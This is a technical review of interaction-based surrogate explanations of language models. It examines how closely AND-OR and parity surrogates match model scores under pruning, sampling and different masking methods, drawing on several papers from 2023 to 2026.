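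The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two surrogates also differed in who wrote them and in the kinds of terms they used. Their inputs also weren't masked prompts. For an AND-OR surrogate, an analyst can measure the trade-off between length and accuracy by keeping the largest 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 terms, with and without refitting, and recording the full-prompt error, R² and maximum error each time. This requires no further runs of the language model, because all the scores are already in the table. Readers can then use the results to decide how many terms are worth keeping.

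## How closely have AND-OR surrogates matched real language models?

Published plots show that surrogates' scores closely follow those of language models, even after researchers removed most of the terms. But the papers below give no R², maximum error or full-prompt error for these surrogates, although the researchers had all the scores needed to calculate them. None of the papers gives the number of prompts covered by its matching test.

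| Paper | Date | Models | Input variables | Terms in the surrogate | Evidence of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 2023 | OPT-1.3B | not stated | top 50 to 200, AND only | sorted curves with an error band |
| Zhang and colleagues | May 2026 | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, Gemma-3-4B | not stated; ten in an example | unclear, probably all | sorted curves and histograms |
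| Wang and colleagues | July 2026 | GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models | 13 stated; ten or eleven in examples | all, AND only | the matching theorem |
| *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* | August 2026 | several open models | varies; 13 in an example | top 3% or 5%, AND and OR | sorted curves |

A complete surrogate is certain to match, so only a test of a pruned surrogate can fail.

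### The first test, on OPT-1.3B

The 2023 test is now mainly of historical interest. Shen and colleagues had OPT-1.3B write sentences about physics, medicine, art and other subjects, and explained the log-odds of the next word it chose. They built surrogates from the 50, 100, 150 and 200 largest AND terms and compared them with the model on every masked copy of each sentence. In the plots, the surrogates follow the model's sorted scores, and the error band usually narrows with more terms.

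Even a rough match with 200 terms or fewer is evidence of structure in OPT-1.3B's scores, because random scores would not have given this result. With ten words and independent random scores, the largest AND weights would tend to be on sets of seven or more words, since the noise in a weight grows with the size of its set. A surrogate with all 176 AND terms of that size would typically miss the full-prompt score by about 400 times the standard deviation of the scores.

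The paper doesn't give the number of variables, so it's unclear how sparse a surrogate with 200 AND terms is. Ten variables produce 1,023 possible terms, so 200 would be about a fifth of them. With eight variables there are only 255, and the surrogate would keep most of them.

Some of the prompts were also easy to summarize. For one that ends "in uniform motion in a straight", the model predicts "line". The term on "straight" alone has a weight of 9.65, which multiplies the odds of "line" by about 15,500, while the next-largest term in the paper's list has a weight of 0.62. A surrogate with a single weight might match that prompt well. Joint terms matter more in a sentence about brain cells that ends with "electrical and", where the model predicts "chemical". The pair "electrical" and "and" has a weight of 4.82, compared with 3.46 for "electrical" alone. An additive baseline would have shown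 which kind of prompt was more common.

Shen and colleagues also use the terms to explain the model's mistakes. When OPT-1.3B outputs that Isaac Newton was born in the village of Newton, they attribute the error mainly to a term on "Newton" with a weight of 6.26. For this prompt, they list only terms that raise the wrong answer's score. Without the negative terms and the bias, readers can't calculate the surrogate's score and compare it with the model's.

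### Terms shared by similar sentences

A second experiment on OPT-1.3B tested whether similar sentences have similar terms. In one pair, the sentences describe diabetes as "a disease that affects" or "a condition that impairs" the body's ability to use glucose. The researchers took the largest terms from each sentence and divided the weight the two lists share by the weight they cover together. Weights with opposite signs count as sharing nothing.

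| Terms taken from each sentence | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.565 | 0.528 | 0.476 | 0.454 | 0.433 | 0.416 |

If both lists have the same total weight, a similarity of 0.565 means they share about 72% of it, and 0.416 means about 59%. The calculation ignores any term containing a word that appears in only one of the sentences, so a term on "disease" can't lower the result. There is no comparison with unrelated sentences to show how much similarity to expect by chance.

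No theorem guarantees that terms will recur, so the similarity is a finding about the model. Adding terms usually brought the surrogate closer to the model's scores, but the similarity declined because smaller terms recurred less, even between sentences with nearly the same meaning. Some of these smaller terms may be corrections specific to one sentence.

### The May 2026 tests

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, helps some language models and harms others. Before relying on surrogates to find out, they checked the match on three data sets:

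- Reddit comments labelled by emotion, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
- legal questions, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct
- general instructions, with Gemma-3-4B-it

The surrogate's outputs reportedly stay close to the model's sorted scores in every case, with normalised errors concentrated around zero.

It is unclear whether the researchers removed any terms from the surrogates before the comparison. The appendix presents the plots as evidence for the matching theorem, which is about complete surrogates. But the paper's formula for the surrogate adds up only selected terms, and its algorithm selects those above a threshold that the paper doesn't specify. The surrogates were probably complete, since the plots come straight after the proof and the accompanying text doesn't mention dropping terms. If so, the match was guaranteed apart from the small noise corrections.

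The maximum normalised error would settle the question. If the surrogate includes every term, the 1% cap on noise corrections limits this error to 0.01, or to 0.02 if the bias keeps its uncorrected value. A maximum well above that limit would mean that terms were missing or the code had a fault.

The number of variables used in the matching test is also uncertain. A worked example about face masks in New York has ten, and according to the appendix, fewer than ten pieces of text are often enough, but neither figure refers to that test.

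A separate experiment in the same paper used incomplete sets of terms. Zhang and colleagues split the terms into those that survived fine-tuning and those that it removed, added up the weights in each group, and converted each total to a probability for the correct token. The surviving terms gave a lower prediction loss on test examples than the removed terms. The researchers conclude that the surviving terms are sufficient for basic inference.

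This is weak evidence that those terms match the model. The loss compares the terms with the correct answer, so terms that overstate the model's confidence in that answer get a lower loss than terms that reproduce that confidence. The printed formula also leaves out the bias. In the "green hand" example, the weights add up to 5, which converts to a probability of 99.3% for "beginner". With the bias of −4 included, the probability is 73%, which is what the model gave. Leaving out the bias lowers the loss but makes the match to the model much worse.

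### Large terms in distilled models

In the July paper, Wang and colleagues study distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They rely on the matching theorem and don't test a pruned surrogate, though several of their conclusions concern only the largest terms. For example, they compare the top 10% of terms in each student with the top 10% in its teacher. For LLaMA-7B, 21% of these terms were the same before distillation and 22% to 32% afterwards, depending on the method. Two random selections would share about 10%. This overlap doesn't show that either list of terms reproduces a model's scores.

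The paper also gives a reason to doubt that short lists always work. In student models that had not been distilled, Wang and colleagues found weights spread out relatively evenly, without the sharp peak near zero that appeared after distillation. These models include OPT-1.3B, in which Shen and colleagues had found only a few large terms. The results may disagree because the two papers explain different scores, and a short list that suits one score may not suit the other. Shen and colleagues explain the score of a single next word, while Wang and colleagues explain the score of a whole answer and mask only words in the instruction.

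Even after distillation, the weights on terms involving many words were not very concentrated. The researchers measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all weights are the same size and close to 1 when a single term has nearly all the weight. For terms on at least a third of the variables, GPT-2-0.1B had coefficients between 0.52 and 0.57 across six distillation methods, and LLaMA-7B had 0.45 after the most basic one. Independent random scores drawn from a bell curve would give about 0.45 with seven variables and 0.50 with 13. By this measure, the distilled models' high-order terms look much like noise, so an analyst who drops most of them would need to check the resulting error.

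The exact comparison depends on the number of variables, which the paper reports inconsistently. According to the appendix, the researchers used 13 words per prompt and excluded common words such as "the", but the printed examples have ten or eleven variables, including "the".

### Multiple-choice questions

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* has the clearest recent test of pruned surrogates. The paper compares 50 open models on multiple-choice questions and, for several of them, plots how well the surrogate matches the model. The input variables are the words in the question and the answer options, while the surrounding template stays fixed. The researchers kept the largest 3% or 5% of AND and OR terms and described the remaining error as minimal.

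The number of terms a percentage represents depends on the number of variables. With ten variables, 3% and 5% of the terms are about 61 and 102. The paper's example is a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. It has 13 variables, which give 16,384 terms, so 3% and 5% are about 490 and 820 terms, too many for a person to read.

Still, a close match with 5% of the terms would be a substantial finding, because the surrogate would be using only about one weight for every ten scores it reproduces. As with OPT-1.3B, an additive baseline would show how much of the match depends on joint terms.

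The match in the plots is an experimental result that theory does not guarantee, and another model or prompt might not repeat it. The appendix suggests that theory does guarantee a good match with few terms, because the sparsity theorem can be applied to OR terms by exchanging "present" and "masked". The exchange is valid, but the theorem's assumptions must then hold with the roles reversed. Suppose the OR part of a score keeps 90% of its rise when half the words are masked, as we might expect when words are redundant. In the reversed version, masking half the words produces only 10% of the total change. The third assumption then requires p to be at least 3.3, compared with estimates of 0.9 to 1.5 for the AND terms of early language models, and the bound on the number of large terms becomes much looser.

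Unlike the plots, the rest of the paper uses the terms whose rescaled weight is above 0.1, roughly 10% of the largest weight. It measures how much these terms change when the template changes slightly, for instance from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". When the model's answer also changed, about half of the terms reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and a similar size. In the paper's case studies, 60% to 80% of the terms were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

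The researchers attribute this instability to the models. Some of it could come from the fitting procedure, since repeated fits to the same BERT model and sentence also gave largely different terms. Repeating the fit with an unchanged template would separate the two causes. Surrogates fitted under the two templates could both match the scores closely and still give quite different explanations.

### Held-out masks and independent tests

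All the plots compare the surrogate with the model on the same masked states used to compute the surrogate's weights, so they can't show how well it predicts scores that weren't used to build it.

The tests also come from a small group of researchers. Quanshi Zhang, whose group developed the method, is the corresponding author of the 2023 and May 2026 papers. Wen Shen, the first author of the 2023 paper, is a corresponding author of the July and August papers. The August test repeats the 2023 one with newer models and OR terms, but it isn't an independent replication because Shen worked on both. Kang et al. and Butler et al., who belong to a separate group, do publish R² values, but for surrogates with a different formula.

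## How can the match be checked on long prompts?

Scoring every masked state stops being practical at around 20 input variables, which require more than a million runs of the model. At ten runs per second, that takes about 29 hours, and 30 variables would take more than three years. For longer prompts, the analyst has to use a sample of the masked states.

### Fitting on some masks and testing on others

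The usual approach is to draw random masks, run the model on each, and split the masks into two groups. The surrogate's terms and weights come only from the scores in the first group. The second group is held out to test how well the surrogate predicts the model's scores on new masks.

Without held-out masks, a high R² can be as uninformative as the complete surrogate's perfect match. The threshold and the number of terms are also part of the fit, so researchers have to set both before looking at the held-out scores.

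Longer prompts don't require more held-out masks. With 1,000 masks and roughly bell-shaped errors, an R² of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.01 at any prompt length. Rare errors are harder to catch. An AND term with ten words is on in only one of every 1,024 random masks on average, so there is more than a one-in-three chance that it is off in all 1,000.

### Why the full prompt needs its own test

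Random masks of a long prompt almost never keep every word. For a 20-word prompt, 10,000 random masks have about a 1% chance of including the full prompt, and for 100 words the chance is about 1 in 10²⁶. Masks that remove only a few words are also rare. About 99.9% of the random masks of a 100-word prompt keep between 34 and 66 words, so a held-out R² on these masks measures how well the surrogate matches the model when roughly half the words are blanked out.

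The full prompt should always be scored, since this takes only one extra run. Masking one word at a time takes another 100 runs for a 100-word prompt. A few hundred masks that each hide between two and ten words would cover the range between the full prompt and the random masks. The surrogate shouldn't be fitted on any of these test masks.

Another solution is to change how the masks are drawn. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) first pick how many variables to keep, with every number equally likely, and then pick which ones. With 100 words, about 11% of these masks keep at least 90. An R² calculated on them gives more weight to nearly complete prompts, so it isn't comparable with one from ordinary random masks.

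### How noise grows in AND weights

AND weights estimated from a limited sample of scores are fragile, because the variance of their noise doubles with each extra word in the term. If the scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in a two-word weight and 0.8 in a six-word weight.

Real noise need not be independent from one masked state to the next. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) instead added random noise to networks' inputs, and the variance of the AND weights again rose roughly exponentially with the number of variables. In a sampled fit, the many small effects that a short surrogate leaves out also behave much like noise, even if the model returns the same score every time.

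### The sparse Möbius transform

The Möbius transform converts scores into AND weights. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute it from far fewer scores when only a few weights are nonzero.

The method uses differences between scores to find the sums of groups of weights. In the "green hand" example, masking "green" in the full prompt lowers the score from 1 to −3. The drop of 4 is the sum of the AND weights that involve "green", 0.5 and 3.5. Other masks give the sums of other groups. When a group has only one non-zero weight, the algorithm can identify that weight and subtract it from the sum of every other group that contains it. This often leaves another group with only one non-zero weight, and the process repeats.

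For K non-zero weights on n variables, the number of model runs needed grows in proportion to K × n. If no term has more than t words, the number grows only as K × t × log n. These guarantees assume that the non-zero weights are scattered at random among the possible sets and that the other weights are zero apart from well-behaved noise.

For BERT-type models, a few thousand AND weights out of a million brought R² close to 1 on film reviews and multiple-choice questions with about 20 variables. This is strong evidence of structure in the scores, but a few thousand weights are far too many to read. On the multiple-choice questions, joint terms improved only slightly on an additive formula, probably because the answer was usually in a single sentence.

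A year later, Kang and colleagues reported that the algorithm fails in practice because the AND weights amplify noise. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list it as one way to extend AND-OR surrogates to longer inputs.

In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) choose each mask using the scores so far, so they don't need to assume random scatter. Finding 100 terms of up to five words each in a 1,000-word prompt would take a few thousand runs, ignoring a constant factor. Their algorithm discards any group of weights that sums to zero, which assumes that non-zero weights never cancel exactly. With a language model, an analyst would also have to discard groups with small sums, and could lose two large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel. The experiments used networks from logic circuits and metabolism, whose weights are much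 cleaner than a language model's.

### SPEX: parity terms and designed masks

SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the noise problem by fitting a different kind of term. A parity term adds its coefficient F(S) when an even number of its words are present and subtracts it when the number is odd:

φ(T) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(S)

This is the Fourier transform for variables that are either on or off. The "green hand" scores give a constant of −2.375 and coefficients of −1.125 for "green", −1.375 for "hand" and 0.875 for the pair. When both words are present, only the one-word terms change sign, so the total is −2.375 + 1.125 + 1.375 + 0.875 = 1.

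Each coefficient is an average over the scores, with some signs reversed, so averaging reduces the noise. With noise of 0.1 and 10,000 random masks, the error in a coefficient is about 0.001, however many words the term has. Parity terms are uncorrelated across the full set of masks, so dropping a term with coefficient F adds exactly F² to the mean squared error, whatever else the analyst drops. Dropping the pair above adds 0.875², which is why the best additive formula missed every "green hand" score by 0.875.

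A 100-word prompt has about 79 million possible parity terms on up to five words, too many to try one by one. SPEX finds the large ones as follows:

1. Choose masks that sort the coefficients into 256 bins, so that the scores reveal the sum of the coefficients in each bin. Do this three times with different random sortings.
2. Repeat each batch of masks with a certain set of words flipped, so that present words become masked and masked words become present. A coefficient changes sign if its term contains an odd number of the flipped words.
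3. In a bin dominated by one coefficient, read off the pattern of sign changes to work out which words are in the term.
4. Subtract that coefficient from its bins in the other sortings, and repeat until no new terms appear.

The "green hand" terms illustrate the third step. Flipping "green" reverses the signs of the coefficients for "green" and the pair, and flipping "hand" reverses the signs of the coefficients for "hand" and the pair, so only the pair's coefficient changes sign both times.

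Small coefficients in the same bin can make some signs wrong. SPEX therefore chooses which words to flip using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. With the paper's setting, basic decoding is certain to work if the number of words in the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. This guarantee covers a two-word term with up to three wrong signs, but it covers a five-word term only if every sign is right.

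Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three data sets. The first had 160 film reviews, which a fine-tuned DistilBERT model classified as positive or negative. The others were 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, and 100 from DROP, which require counting or arithmetic based on a paragraph. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered both sets of questions, and the score was the average log-probability per token of its original answer rather than log-odds. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards.

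The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per prompt. The additive and pairwise formulas are regressions on random masks. The additive formula has terms for single words (or sentences), and the pairwise formula also has terms for pairs.

| Data and input variables | SPEX | Additive | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
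| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | not run |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not run |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | not run |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | not run |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not run |

The paper summarizes SPEX's gain over word-by-word methods on long inputs as up to 20%. On prompts of 64 or more variables, the gain in R² ranges from 0.04 to 0.24. Joint effects clearly matter on most of these prompts. But where pairwise formulas were feasible, their R² was usually within 0.05 of SPEX's, and slightly higher on one group of HotpotQA questions. The exception was the shortest HotpotQA prompts, of 8 to 15 sentences, where SPEX had an R² of 0.87 and the pairwise formula 0.63.

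The perfect score on the shortest reviews is weak evidence that the surrogate can predict scores for new masks. A 15-word review has only 32,768 possible masks and an 8-word review has 256, while SPEX uses at least 16,128 masks for the fit. Most of the test masks must therefore have been in the fit already, and the same is true of the shortest HotpotQA prompts. This overlap is negligible for the long prompts, where R² is much lower. On the longest DROP paragraphs, the average R² is 0.55, which means typical errors are two-thirds as large as the standard deviation of the scores. Kang and colleagues also measure the effect of removing influential words and the overlap with sentences that people marked as necessary, but they don't report the error on the full prompt.

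SPEX needs about 31,000 runs for a 100-word prompt and 43,000 for a 1,000-word prompt. It can also fail if the model's scores don't come from a small number of terms. For moderate lengths, Kang and colleagues suggest listing every parity term up to a certain order and fitting them all with the lasso. A 30-word prompt has a manageable 4,526 terms of up to three words, counting the constant. They found that this method usually gave a higher R² than regression on AND terms.

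### ProxySPEX: finding terms with decision trees

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs by using a pattern in SPEX's results. When a parity term had a large coefficient, the terms with one word fewer usually did too. In film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of these shorter terms also had coefficients among the largest.

AND-like behaviour would produce this pattern by itself. A single AND term of weight 3.2 on five words, with no smaller effects, becomes 32 parity coefficients of size 0.1, one for every subset of the five words. So a hierarchy of parity terms doesn't show that the smaller groups of words have AND effects of their own.

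ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains small decision trees to predict the scores. For "green hand", the first tree might test whether "hand" is present and, if so, whether "green" is too. It would return −3 or 1 when "hand" is present, depending on "green", and −3.75 when "hand" is missing. Each later tree is trained to predict the remaining errors, and ProxySPEX scales down each correction to avoid overfitting. Two words can form a joint term only if some tree tests both on the same path. An exact calculation then converts the trees into parity coefficients. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients and refits them if that improves the predictions.

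ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² on film reviews and image captions with about a tenth as many model runs. Because fitting the trees takes time, the overall speed-up was about three times for the reviews and five times for the captions. Across four data sets, with 1,000 test masks per prompt, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of additive formulas fitted with the lasso. The paper's main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the HotpotQA and DROP questions, but its appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so it is unclear which model produced those results.

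Butler and colleagues also found that about 200 parity coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the R² of the full set of trees. They report this only for film reviews and image captions, and the R² is compared with that of the trees, so if the trees predict the model poorly, the 200 coefficients will too. The trees also did worse on artificial scores made of ten five-variable parity terms and no smaller ones.

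### Converting parity terms into AND and OR terms

Few readers could make sense of a term that depends on whether an even number of words is present, so the last step is to convert the surrogate. Both papers give the formula for AND weights, and Butler and colleagues derive the one for OR weights:

A(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(R), over all R ⊇ S

O(S) = −(−2)^|S| Σ (−1)^|R| F(R), over all R ⊇ S

For "green hand", the AND weight on the pair is 4 × 0.875 = 3.5, and the weight on "green" is −2 × (−1.125 + 0.875) = 0.5, as before. Each formula describes all the scores with only one kind of term. To use both kinds, an analyst could split each coefficient into an AND part and an OR part and look for the split with the smallest total weight. With 200 coefficients, the analyst would have 200 numbers to adjust, instead of one for every masked state.

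A short parity surrogate can become a long AND-OR one. A parity term on k words expands into AND weights on all 2^k subsets of those words, counting the empty set. This is the result for a single five-word term with a coefficient of 0.1:

| Words in the set | Number of sets | AND weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (bias) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.6 |
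| 5 | 1 | −3.2 |

The parity term never changes the score by more than 0.1, yet the absolute values of these weights add up to 24.3. Two hundred such terms that share only the empty set would give 6,200 AND terms. But if the list of parity terms includes every subset of every term, the conversion adds none, because each AND term is a subset of some parity term. Most subsets were on the lists that Butler and colleagues examined, so the AND surrogate may not be much longer than the parity surrogate, though its weights can still be large and cancel each other.

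The conversion also multiplies errors in the coefficients. An error of 0.001 in a six-word coefficient becomes an error of 0.064 in the six-word AND weight. This is still much smaller than the 0.8 error from calculating the weight directly from 64 noisy scores, as long as the surrogate keeps only a few of the parity terms that contain those six words.

### What to recheck after conversion and pruning

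Before the analyst drops any terms, the AND-OR surrogate should agree with the parity surrogate on every mask. Comparing them on a few hundred masks and the full prompt takes little compute and can reveal programming errors.

Once pruning starts, the R² of the parity surrogate no longer applies. Suppose an analyst keeps the bias in the table above and drops every other weight smaller than 1. The five weights of 1.6 and the weight of −3.2 remain, and the surrogate returns 4.9 on the full prompt instead of −0.1. So the analyst has to measure several things again on the final list of terms:

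- R² and the largest error on held-out masks
- the error on the full prompt
- the errors on masks that hide only a few words
- the R² of an additive formula on the same held-out masks

If the analyst refits the remaining weights, the refit should use only the original fitting masks. An analyst who tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the best held-out R² needs a fresh set of masks for the final test.

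### Successors and outside comparisons in 2026

The closest successor to ProxySPEX is ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026. It also fits decision trees to masked scores, but it extracts joint effects from the trees much faster and can then estimate a correction for what they missed. The correction helps most below about 30 variables and can make the estimates worse on longer inputs. Across 54 data sets, including some with language models, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude.

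Those errors mostly concern Shapley-type interaction values, which average a joint effect over many contexts. Accurate values don't guarantee a match to the scores, since even the exact Shapley weights for "green hand" had an R² of 0.61. A simpler version of ProxySHAP is more relevant here because it replaces the trees with a regression on AND terms up to a chosen order. This version was competitive with the trees and sometimes better, but it needs too many terms to be practical for long prompts or high orders.

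*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an outside comparison of ProxySPEX with a method that has no joint terms. The task was to find the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B relies on for mathematics, rather than important words in a prompt. The method without joint terms did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, even though ProxySPEX searched only 96 of the 1,024 heads. But 500 is a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues had used for similar experiments, so the comparison tested ProxySPEX with very few evaluations.

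*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) argues that people should test an explanation method on at least dozens of varied tasks before relying on it. It lists SPEX, which Yu co-authored, among the methods that struggle to meet parts of their standard. SPEX's main tests covered three data sets and ProxySPEX's covered four. There is even less evidence for AND-OR surrogates. *Learning to Understand* reports R² for short lists of AND terms, but only with about 20 variables, and none of these papers reports it for a surrogate that combines AND and OR terms.

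## Does a match on masked prompts carry over to ordinary text?

A held-out mask tests the surrogate on a prompt with a new set of words removed, but people rarely send a language model prompts with half the words missing. Only the full prompt is certain to be ordinary text, so a close match on masked prompts doesn't show that the surrogate's terms describe how the model handles ordinary text. The terms also depend on what the analyst puts in place of a missing word.

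### What replaces a masked word

Shen and colleagues used the padding token, a filler that evens out the lengths of texts processed together, reasoning that it has no meaning. But *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that training never adjusts the padding token's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model), so it could happen to lie close to a real word's embedding. The paper recommends the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a stand-in for any word.

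Wang and colleagues also use a mask token, as does *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. Both papers state that it avoids out-of-distribution artefacts, which are effects that arise only because an input is unlike the training data. That is plausible for BERT, but Wang and colleagues study GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA, which are trained to predict the next token, not to fill in blanks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models have no learned representation of a missing word. The model in that paper does have one, because it is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens.

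The blank can also be a vector found by optimisation, as in *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They argue that a bad blank removes only part of a variable's influence and may add some of its own. For example, black patches over a bird's forehead, eyes and beak could form a black line that the network responds to. They look for the blank that leaves the fewest and weakest effects. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their measure of leftover and newly created effects was 0.66 with zeros, 0.80 with average pixel values and 0.12 with learned values. This comparison favours the learned values because they were chosen to keep effects weak.

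Deleting a word leaves only real words in the prompt. But *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes that deletion shifts the later tokens to new positions and requires tokenizing the text again. That paper instead leaves the word in place and stops the model from attending to it, which requires access to the attention mechanism.

Each masking method produces its own table of scores. A ten-word prompt has 1,024 scores in each table, and two methods are guaranteed to give the same score only for the full prompt. The complete surrogate built from either table matches that table perfectly.

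### Two maskings, two opposite weights

Suppose the "green hand" scores used so far came from replacing words with a learned blank, and deleting the words instead gives different scores. The numbers are again made up.

| Words present | Score with a learned blank | Score with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | −3 |
| "green" only | −3.5 | 0 |
| "hand" only | −3 | −1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With the learned blank, the AND weight on the pair is 3.5. With deletion it is 1 − 0 − (−1) + (−3) = −1, and the weights on "green" and "hand" are 3 and 2. The two words therefore reinforce each other in the first surrogate but are partly redundant in the second, perhaps because "green" can mean "inexperienced" without "hand".

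Adding OR terms doesn't remove the conflict. No matter how the analyst divides the scores between AND and OR, the pair's AND weight minus its OR weight is 3.5 for the learned blank and −1 for deletion. If we use the first surrogate to predict the deletion scores, its R² is −0.97, worse than predicting their average every time.

A calculation based on an example from Ren and colleagues shows how a blank can reverse a sign. Let a network's output be w(x − 2)(y − 3), where the actual inputs are x = 3 and y = 4. The right blanks are 2 and 3, because setting either input to its blank then makes the output zero. With blanks a and b, the AND weight on the pair is

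A({x, y}) = w(3 − a)(4 − b)

With the right blanks, the pair's weight is w and there are no other terms. Ren and colleagues also try a = b = 1, which changes the pair's weight to 6w and adds a bias of 2w and single-variable weights of −4w and −3w. With a = 4 and b = 3, the pair's weight is −w. They prove that m wrong blanks can turn one such AND term into as many as 2^m terms, so five wrong blanks could produce 32.

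### The out-of-distribution objection

A ten-word prompt has 1,024 masked states, and 638 of them mask at least half the words. A model will have seen little text like that in training. A common complaint is that when masking a word lowers the score, nobody can tell whether the score fell because the word's information was missing or because the input was strange.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider that argument too weak. For a single trained model, they say, replacing the word is clearly what changed the output. They object instead that people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to use words as evidence. If the training data had no blanks, the model's response to one depends partly on chance, such as its random starting weights.

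Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in that training, so its score is largely arbitrary. Every explanation compares a word's score with that number. In an AND-OR surrogate, the corresponding number is the score of the fully masked prompt. It sets the bias, and if the surrogate has only AND terms, it also enters the formula for every weight.

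Hase and colleagues then measured how much the way tokens are blanked out affects accuracy. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, from different random seeds, on each of two tasks: classifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five methods. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and with blocked attention. On the sentiment task, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did. Each method removed the same tokens, so the differences came from the method alone.

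Adding a masked copy of every example to BERT's training data raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and left little difference between the masking methods. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six data sets. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate on ordinary text but differ greatly on masked text. Each model's surrogate could match it perfectly, yet the two surrogates could have very different terms.

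BERT and RoBERTa are small and old, but *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) includes a newer language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sridhar and colleagues gave it medical exam questions and compared how often it chose each answer with and without some words replaced by "UNKWORDS". A shift in these frequencies is called missingness bias. The term comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a study of image classifiers. Blacking out pixels pushed the classifiers' predictions towards unrelated classes and made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Sridhar and colleagues report that the severity of the bias depends strongly on the share of the input that is missing.

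A bias of this kind can create joint terms that have nothing to do with the words. Suppose that, only because the text looks damaged, masking either of two words alone lowers the score by 1 and masking both lowers it by 3. The AND weight on the pair is then 0 + 1 + 1 − 3 = −1.

Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by applying a linear correction to the model's output scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on the originals. Across medical images, text and tables, this often worked as well as retraining the model or better, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial. But a single linear correction may change little for a surrogate. If it turns every score v into 0.8v + 1, all the weights shrink by a fifth and none changes sign. The researchers got better results with a separate correction for each share of missing words, which could remove the −1 above.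 But the surrogate would then explain the corrected scores, not those of the model people use.

### Edits the surrogate can't represent

Even with an ideal blank, the surrogate's variables record only whether a particular word is present in a particular prompt. The table shows the result of applying the first "green hand" surrogate to an edited sentence anyway, counting each of the two words as present or missing.

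| Edited phrase | Surrogate's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "a hand green" | 1 | Both words are present, and order doesn't count |
| "not a green hand" | 1 | There is no variable for "not" |
| "a new hand" | −3 | "Green" is missing, and there is no variable for "new" |
| "a novice" | −4 | Both words are missing |

The last score corresponds to a probability of 1.8% for "beginner", although "novice" means almost the same thing. The surrogate makes no predictions about synonyms, new words or different word orders, so this isn't a wrong prediction. A lawyer who reads that "with an axe" has a large weight might assume that "with a hatchet" would affect the judgment similarly, which may be true of the model but doesn't follow from the surrogate.

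### Simplified networks on new data

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a simplified network that matches the original on familiar data still matches it on new data. The researchers trained two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models were tested on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. The researchers then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to, reducing them from 32 dimensions to as few as four.

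On bracket patterns from the training data, the four-dimensional version matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the four-dimensional version differed from it considerably. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and an eight-dimensional version did poorly at some depths the original handled well. Another simplified version, which put all the attention on one bracket, was slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested strings. Judging the original by a simplified version can therefore lead us to underestimate or overestimate how well it handles new inputs.

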